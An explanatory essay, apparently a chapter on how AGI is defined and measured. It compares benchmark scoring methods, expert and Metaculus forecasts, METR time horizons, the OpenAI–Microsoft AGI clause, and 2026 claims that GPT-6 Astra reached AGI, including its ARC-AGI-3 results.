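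The list has ten entries, each worth 10 per cent of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so neither could carry what it learned in one conversation into the next unless another program saved notes and gave them back to the model. Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures are a record of how uneven models were in 2025 and how fast they had improved.

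A total like this depends on the method of adding up. Consider a system that is perfect on nine of ten abilities and scores zero on memory. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten:

(9 × 100 + 0) ÷ 10 = 90 per cent

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a system that scores zero on any one of them gets 0 per cent overall.

Taking the arithmetic mean assumes that abilities can compensate for each other, so that ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten missing points in memory. This is reasonable if the abilities are used for separate tasks, such as doing sums and translating letters. With a geometric mean, a score of zero in any ability makes the overall score zero, which assumes that every ability is necessary for general intelligence. This is closer to the truth for a long project, where good reasoning is wasted if the system later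 forgets its conclusions.

Neither assumption fits people very well. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of the brain of Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy, and left him almost unable to form new long-term memories of facts and events. He still scored above average on an IQ test. Rating his intelligence at zero would be absurd, but a rating of 90 per cent would give an employer little idea of how disabled he was, since he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

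The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small changes near zero. If the system's memory score rises from 0 to 1 per cent, its geometric mean jumps from 0 to 63 per cent, the same as for a system that scores 63 per cent on everything. The arithmetic mean rises only from 90 to 90.1 per cent. Tests are seldom precise enough to tell 0 from 1 per cent reliably, so a small measurement error could change the overall score by 63 points. The geometric mean would also have given both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, hiding the progress between them.

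The arithmetic mean has its own weakness, because it depends on how psychologists divide up the mind. If they split memory into two abilities and the system scored zero on both, its total would fall from 90 to 82 per cent, even though the system had not changed.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes grouping tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and scoring a system by its worst result in each family rather than averaging across abilities. To reach a given level, the system must pass a threshold in every family. This avoids the jump from 0 to 63, since a memory score of 1 per cent would fail nearly any threshold that 0 per cent would fail. But a single badly designed test can then keep a system from reaching a level, and someone still has to choose the thresholds.

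### Profiles instead of totals

Burnell and colleagues, another group at Google DeepMind, report a profile instead of a total. They also list ten cognitive faculties, though only some match Hendrycks's ten. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these to work together. They don't count speed, which made up a tenth of Hendrycks's total, as a faculty because it depends partly on things like hardware, but they would measure it alongside every faculty.

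One proposal is to give the same tests, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. A system's result for each faculty, such as reasoning or learning, is the percentage of those adults it outperforms. The results are reported separately, so a reader could see that a system outperforms 99 per cent of the adults at reasoning but 10 per cent at learning.

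They write that a system below the human median on any of the ten faculties will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested.

Most people would fall short of the middle pattern on at least one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The true share is larger because people who are good at one tend to be good at others. A machine with this profile would be more evenly capable than a typical human.

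The framework is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They criticise earlier tests, including Chollet's and Hendrycks's, for covering too little of human thinking and lacking solid comparisons with people. They also admit that nobody has yet shown how much each faculty matters to performance on real tasks.

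Another difficulty is deciding what to test. Companies sell models together with search engines, memory stores and other software, often without revealing how the parts fit together. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, but they acknowledge that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the result measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. They suggest at least giving the human volunteers the same tools.

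### How much people have to adjust

Ability tests leave out the work that engineers do to make a system succeed. In the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Boris Kriuk (2026) measures narrowness by this work. Developers choose many settings, called hyperparameters, that a system does not learn from its data, such as network size, learning speed and when to stop training. Kriuk estimates that a typical project involves at least fifty such choices. He defines a system as adaptive to the extent that it needs none of them and still performs competitively across diverse tasks.

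Kriuk thus distinguishes four stages. Narrow systems leave many settings to people. Automated systems use another program to choose the settings, but that program has settings of its own. Adaptive systems leave no settings to people, and general systems also form their own goals. Kriuk says that every existing system still leaves some settings to people.

The General Problem Solver shows why this measure is useful. Its method was general, but by Kriuk's standard the program was narrow, because people had to do so much preparation for each new problem. To move an image classifier from X-rays to satellite photographs, engineers have to collect new examples and retrain it. A language model may need only a paragraph of instructions for a new use, so it counts as much less narrow. But Kriuk insists that choosing those instructions is still a kind of tuning, and that people have only moved to a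 different stage of the process.

Adjustments are hard to count. Ten on–off switches may take less thought than one setting with a million possible values. A developer can also reduce the count by fixing the settings in advance. A pocket calculator has no settings to tune, so it would count as adaptive if not for the condition about diverse tasks. It is also unclear how to weigh a user's single sentence against the decisions of the hundreds of people who built the model.

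Kriuk wants systems to change their own structure as well. He objects that a large language model does not become a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, when a problem is better suited to one. But the model can write a decision-tree program, which is usually enough for someone who needs the problem solved.

### Where the proposals disagree

| Proposal | What earns a high rating | Human yardstick | Autonomy |
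|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Learning new tasks from little knowledge and practice | The range of tasks people can learn | Not part of the definition |
| Morris and colleagues | Doing most non-physical tasks well, including learning new ones | Adults with the relevant skill | Rated on a separate scale |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A high total over ten abilities | A well-educated adult | Not scored |
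| Burnell and colleagues | No weakness in any of ten faculties | Adults who completed secondary school | Planning counts, acting unsupervised does not |
| Kriuk | Needing no adjustment by people | None | A general system forms its own goals |

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions by whether they require a machine to do tasks straight away or to be able to learn them. They prefer learning, partly because it has an obvious measure, how fast a system adapts, while a definition based on performance needs an endless list of tests. This overstates the difference, because someone still has to choose the tasks used to measure speed, and Chollet needed 1,000 puzzles to cover one narrow kind of learning.

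The choice of definition affects which machines rank higher. Suppose one machine has absorbed a huge amount of text and does most office work as well as the median professional, but retains nothing from week to week. Another starts with little knowledge but masters any job after watching it three times. Chollet would call the second more intelligent. On their first day at work, the first would do better on nearly any test of performance, although Morris and colleagues might refuse to call it general because it can't build on what it learns. The first would be more useful to an employer who needs the accounts by Friday, but the second would probably be better for a business that changes every month.

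The human standards differ more than they seem to. A system could write essays better than most adults with a secondary education but worse than most professional writers, so it would meet one standard and fail the other. METR's *AGI*, an undated overview by an organisation that tests AI systems, sets a higher standard still. It reserves the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects lasting months.

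Shane Legg has changed his position on this point. In 2007 he and Hutter wanted a measure that did not refer to people at all, but he later co-authored both of DeepMind's human-based frameworks. In the later one, he and his co-authors acknowledge that its ten faculties do not properly cover some abilities that AI systems already have and people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

The sharpest disagreement is over autonomy. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes autonomy part of the definition. Morris and colleagues instead describe six levels of autonomy, from a person doing everything to an AI acting entirely on its own, and point out that people can choose a low level even for a very capable system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that Chollet's and Hendrycks's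 definitions don't settle whether a system that only answers when asked would qualify.

Suppose a system outperforms nine out of ten professionals at every non-physical task but acts only when asked and stops after each answer. On Morris's grid, it would be an Expert AGI used as a tool. It would not be AGI under OpenAI's charter. It would not be general under Kriuk's definition either, because it forms no goals of its own.

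## How the choice of definition changes forecasts, 2016–2026

Two people who expect the same machines can give very different dates for AGI if they define it differently. In surveys, AI researchers have dated two events that sound almost identical more than half a century apart, which shows how large the effect can be.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, from autumn 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had all published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year.

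One survey question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about full automation of labour, which is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For both questions, respondents were told to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers will adopt.

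The combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047, based on 1,714 answers, and of full automation by 2116, based on 774 answers. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to them. Each published year is the one where the average of all the curves reaches 50 per cent, so it is not a typical researcher's answer.

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier. Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know what accounts for the gap, and offered several possibilities:

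- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- People who answered about full automation first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.
- Some may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
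- Some may have answered about adoption, despite the instruction.

Nobody has shown which of these is right. The second could be tested by asking about the four jobs before asking about HLMI. The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics, which includes their own work, so some may have known best what was difficult about their own jobs.

The gap has appeared in every edition of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the results of the first edition, which had 352 respondents. The fourth edition dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives the fourth edition's main figures.

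| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The latest figures come from the 1,580 researchers who remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. About 10 per cent of those invited replied. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers also predate every model released in 2025 and 2026, so the 2042 figure was already old when it appeared.

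Forecasts can differ with the wording of the question even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, half the respondents named the year when HLMI would reach a given probability, and half gave its probability by a given year. The first group's answers put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast since 2022.

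An easier definition may not produce earlier forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) described a 2019 survey that defined human-level machine intelligence as machines "collectively" doing more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is much easier to meet than the 2016 definition, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Yet respondents gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2060, almost the same year as in the 2016 survey. Perhaps many people overlooked the exact wording and answered about a vaguer idea of machines as good as humans.

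None of these survey targets strictly requires general intelligence. As with Nilsson's employment test, a large enough collection of narrow machines would do.

### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, instead asks its users about a single system that must pass a list of tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier of its two main questions. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had the same aim but a grander title. It asked for a system that can do four things:

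- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, awarded in a contest for chatbots.
- Score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the reader has to know that "it" is the trophy.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school-leavers' exam, working from pictures of the pages and after training on fewer than ten such exams.
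- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its exam answers or describe what it sees in the game, which rules out four separate programs packaged as one system.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also has four tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which suspicious judges can send text, pictures and sound. It must assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hands. It must answer exam questions across a wide range of subjects with at least 75 per cent accuracy in each and 90 per cent on average. It must also solve 90 per cent of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

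In late October 2026, the median forecasts were 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. A year earlier they had been October 2027 and June 2033. Metaculus had not resolved either question. The forecast for the weakly general system still gave a one-quarter chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. A past date was possible because the early rules set the resolution date at the first public description of a system that people later judge to qualify, and some forecasters may think that such a system already exists.

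According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, claimed that models had passed three of the four weaker tests by February 2026, leaving only the Atari game. But the claim relies on a different model for each test (GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT), while the question requires one system to pass all four. Current models would probably do well on the schemas and the exam, but a company that trains on much of the internet would struggle to show that its data included fewer than ten SAT papers, as the rules require. The forecast date therefore depends partly on whether anyone chooses to build a system that meets conditions set in 2020.

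The harder question has a similar problem because it requires the system to assemble a model car. A system that could do every office job would still fail if it couldn't control a robotic hand well enough to fit a small wheel.

### A date with two conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported results from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

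The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that such a system existed, rather than directly forecasting when it would exist. Members estimated the probability that this agreement would come before 2100, and the year it would come, if it came at all. The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability and the year 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

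Reports that experts expect AGI by 2050 omit the condition attached to that forecast. Multiplying the two median answers gives an overall chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent by 2050. For the overall chance to reach 50 per cent, the conditional forecast must reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5 per cent. That is halfway between the experts' 50 per cent point in 2050 and their 75 per cent point in 2065, which puts the date at about 2057. A footnote in the same article also describes the target differently, as the first year a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

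| Target | 50% date | When people answered | Includes physical work? | Must one system do it all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | September 2027 | October 2026 | No | Yes |
| Metaculus, general AI | November 2030 | October 2026 | Yes, the model car | Yes |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2042 | December 2024 | Yes | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 | No | Yes |
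| AI Impacts, full automation | 2098 | December 2024 | Yes | No |

Definitions don't explain all of this spread. The institute's target leaves out physical work, and its panel answered more than a year after AI Impacts' researchers, when AI was considerably more capable. Both differences should have made its date earlier than the HLMI date, but it is eight years later. Who answered and how the questions were asked must also matter.

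### Transformative AI

Some forecasters have stopped asking about general intelligence and ask about AI's effects instead. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy proposed the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted the term to include systems that have enormous effects but lack many human abilities. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

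Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague, made the definition more precise in a 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. The industrial revolution made the world economy grow about ten times faster, so she defined transformative AI as software that could do the same again, raising growth from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 or 30 per cent. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such software and when somebody could afford it. Her estimates of the computing varied hugely with the biological comparison she used. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 10^24 in a billion seconds, or about 32 years, while her figure for the whole of evolution was about 10^41.

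Cotra's median forecast was about 2050. Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she moved it to about 2040, partly because she was now forecasting a less demanding target, an AI able to speed up AI research.

Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone found that people used "transformative AI" for very different amounts of change, and they distinguished three levels. Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most areas, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky's original definition belongs to the third level, so someone who reads a forecast of "transformative AI" with the wrong level in mind can expect that level of change far too early or too late.

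Defining AI by its effects focuses on what most people care about, but the forecast then depends on much more than the machine. A system able to run laboratories and factories would have little effect on growth if regulators banned it. Growth statistics also arrive late, and economists would argue for years about what caused a boom. METR lists two other economic definitions of AGI. One requires $100 billion in profits, which a company could earn from advertising, and the other requires 10 per cent growth in world output.

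By late 2026, AI had produced nothing like Cotra's tenfold acceleration in world growth. There is more room to argue that it had reached Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's narrowest level of transformative AI, most obviously in programming.

### An automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. The group chose this milestone because faster coding could speed up AI research and so bring more capable systems sooner. An automated coder need not be general, much like the coding specialist that Bostrom thought could start an intelligence explosion.

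This target leaves out the choice of what to code. Researchers also decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, and companies have limited computing power for running them. If coding took half of a project's time and an AI did it instantly, the project would finish only twice as fast.

AI companies have made substantial progress towards this target. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported in November that its AI model, Claude, had written more than 90 per cent of the code the company was merging. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of effort by AI agents for each workday of human labour. These figures come from the companies, and neither shows that the staff could leave. The remaining code may be the hardest to write, and people may have specified and checked the rest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*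 (2026) notes that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, then has a model attempt the same tasks. From the results, it fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

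The horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. These times are how long a person needs to do the tasks, and the model may finish much sooner.

Half the time is a low standard for most jobs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Mythos had an 80 per cent horizon of only 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR's curve has this form, where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls:

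**Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^b)**

If *h* is 16 hours, the 80 per cent figure gives a *b* of about 0.85. The same curve predicts 95 per cent success only on tasks of about half an hour, and 99 per cent on tasks of about four minutes. These last two figures are rough, because small errors in the curve have large effects at its ends, but they show why a model with a 16-hour horizon can still be unreliable.

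Forecasts also depend on the reliability required. Suppose the target is a three-month project, about 500 working hours, and the starting point is Mythos in March 2026, when METR evaluated it. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but several recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

| Required success rate | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
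|---|---|---|
| 50% | November 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 80% | August 2028 | Mid-2030 |

The earliest and latest dates for the same task are more than two and a half years apart. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI does months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, close to the August 2028 date.

All these dates depend on a trend in tidy, automatically scored tasks continuing far beyond the tasks METR has tested. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It has too few long tasks, so a few successes or failures can change the result substantially. Since the best models reached that range in 2026, the chart can show that their horizons exceed a certain length but not by how much. The horizon is also a poor measure of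 work that depends on persuading a client or knowing a company's history, and it doesn't measure physical work such as roofing at all. AI Futures uses time horizons in its forecasts, so a fault in METR's measure can affect the forecast for the automated coder too.

### Does a vague target matter?

Critics argue that nobody can score AGI forecasts. A forecaster who predicts AGI by 2030 can't tell whether she was right if, by then, one company announces it and a rival denies it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that even the definition "AI that can match humans at most tasks" leaves open which tasks count and which humans set the standard. Even in an October 2026 poll that gave all 103 researchers the same definition, 22.3 per cent thought that AGI already existed and 19.4 per cent thought it was three to five years away, according to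 Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

The reply is that a rough target was good enough while it was far off. The surveys give this view some support. After ChatGPT appeared, the 2023 respondents put HLMI 13 years earlier and full automation 48 years earlier than the previous survey had, so forecasts for both targets reflected an important development even though the targets were vague.

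In 2016, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was forecast to be 45 years away and full automation 122, a gap too wide to be much help in planning something like a pension system. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people had reported the HLMI figures far more widely, so the public mostly heard about the earlier date. It proposed combining the two questions into one estimate, with a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This prevents people from picking the figure they prefer, but it averages the two answers without explaining why they differ.

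The reply is more convincing for the early, less likely dates. The 2023 survey gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. A government that took either figure seriously would have had reason to start preparing at once.

Now that some targets may be only a few years away, the critics have the better case. A 50 per cent date of 2027 justifies very different decisions this year about what to study or which laws to pass than a date of 2050 does. Yet people still compare such forecasts as if they had the same target. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots well-known forecasters and Metaculus on one chart. It refers to "all" cognitive labour in its title, "most" in a caption and "AGI" on the chart, while the Metaculus questions are about passing particular tests.

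A precise target also lets forecasters discover their mistakes quickly. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80 per cent horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The public's median was 3 hours, and METR's result for Mythos, 3 hours and 6 minutes, passed it on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. They also gave a 50 per cent chance that the horizon would reach 8 hours by 2030, but even at the slower doubling time, it would grow from the Mythos result to 8 hours by early 2027. Either the trend was about to slow sharply or the experts were too cautious, and a test with enough long tasks could show which within about a year.

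## Claims that AGI has arrived, and the evidence for them, 2018–2026

AGI is hard to forecast because the term is vague, which also makes it easy to announce that AGI has arrived. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that it had arrived, or very nearly, with a model called GPT-6 Astra. A year earlier, Microsoft could have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had formally declared AGI.

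### What a declaration could have changed

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. On paper, a rival's credible claim to be close to AGI could therefore oblige OpenAI to stop competing.

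The contract with Microsoft had more force than the charter, because Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), traces the history of this condition. It gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object, and the charter's definition of AGI is too loose to settle such a dispute.

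According to a December 2024 report in The Information, which Willison quotes, the companies agreed in 2023 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test would be easier to apply than the charter's, but a narrow program that designed one hugely profitable drug might pass it.

In October 2025 the companies changed the terms. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI, without naming the panel's members or the test they would use. Several things still depended on AGI:

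- Microsoft's exclusive licence, and its position as the only cloud company selling access to OpenAI's models through a programming interface, would last until AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.
- The two companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft's rights to the models and products themselves no longer depended on it. They ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI.

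The companies rewrote the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032 but lose exclusivity, and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the clause was gone, which is the natural reading, since fixed dates have replaced a declaration of AGI. When OpenAI's president talked about AGI four months later, his remarks apparently had no financial consequences under the agreement.

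### Earlier claims

Several people had already announced AGI, or something close to it. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, still incomplete AGI. They had tried an unreleased version on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, the textbook author who had taken little interest in whether machines really think, went further that year and wrote that AGI was already here. Musser explains their reasoning in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A language model trains on one task, predicting the next word, much as a chess engine trains on chess. But predicting words well requires knowledge of nearly everything people write about. For example, finishing the sentence "She left the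 ice cream in the sun, and an hour later it had" requires knowing that ice cream melts. Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, one that makes the others possible. He accepts that language and reasoning are separable in people, who can lose their language to brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess, but thinks the two are not cleanly separated in these models.

This claim is only about breadth. Agüera y Arcas counts even the first large language models as general, though they could barely write a coherent paragraph. If we accept his use of the term, AGI arrived years ago, and its arrival by itself changed little.

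In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, made a broader case in a comment in *Nature*. They argued that people credit one another with general intelligence without requiring perfection or mastery of every subject, and that current language models qualify by the same standard. The same evidence can mean different things for a person and a machine, however fair a shared standard may seem. A person who passes a law exam can usually also remember a client's instructions the following week. Inferring one ability from another in this way can fail badly for a machine, as it does for Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could only play chess.

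Joscha Bach, an early member of the AGI research community, uses a stricter standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet, and would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made his first claim of the year on Lex Fridman's podcast in March. According to Geo News (2026), Fridman had suggested that an AI able to run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars would qualify as AGI. "I think it's now," Huang answered. He was thinking of an AI agent that creates a short-lived app used by millions of people. He then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. This caveat weakens his claim considerably, because a chief executive's job is mostly to keep a company going for years.

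### What Brockman and Huang said about Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, as Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported. He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but said "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

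He had been less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said either the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He also called AGI "blurry" and said he and his colleagues had once expected a moment that everybody would recognise.

Brockman's argument was about breadth. Earlier models could use a program only if an engineer had written a connector for it, and many programs offer no way to write one. Astra can work from the screen with a mouse and keyboard, so in principle it can use any software that a person can. Agüera y Arcas had made a similar argument about language. In both cases, one skill lets a model attempt many tasks but does not guarantee that it does them well.

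Huang was blunter in his post of 6 September, writing, "AGI has arrived." He credited the more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips on which OpenAI had trained the model. The Free Press Journal reports that he mentioned a further 400,000 Nvidia processors due to come online. Huang sells these chips, so he gains if customers believe that buying more leads to AGI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that investors didn't care.

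Neither man named a definition, a test or a level of performance that would count. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus but also criticizes him for moving the standard. He had helped write the ten-ability definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, but he answered Huang with ten harder tasks from a bet, some of which look more like tests for superintelligence. That criticism is fair, but Huang's claim still lacks a definition.

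OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

The strongest evidence for Brockman's claim came from ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the test and the results. A player gets a series of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, including a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to try moves to learn what they do, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

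ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People can solve all of the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. A machine that wins by blind trial and error will use far more actions.

Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The harnesses differ mainly in what they preserve between turns. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long conversations so that Astra can build on earlier work.

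Suppose Astra spends 20 turns working out that a red tile moves a wall, then forms a hypothesis that blue tiles undo this. The Standard harness loses the hypothesis unless Astra wrote it down, while the Provider Adapter lets Astra continue from where it was.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much reasoning Astra does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
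|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest effort setting with its reasoning preserved than at the highest without it. More effort generally helped when Astra had to rely on its notes, and made almost no difference otherwise. On games it solved both ways, Astra used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) with the Provider Adapter.

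ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The higher score better reflects what a customer can get from Astra with OpenAI's own software. It is also arguably the fairer comparison with people, since the volunteers could remember their reasoning from one turn to the next.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9 per cent score and compares it with 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness but mentions no similar setup for Claude. Astra's lead is probably closer to the gap between 62.7 and 30.2 per cent, which is still large.

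Most surprisingly, Astra with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Since Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, this is better evidence of general ability than another high exam mark would be.

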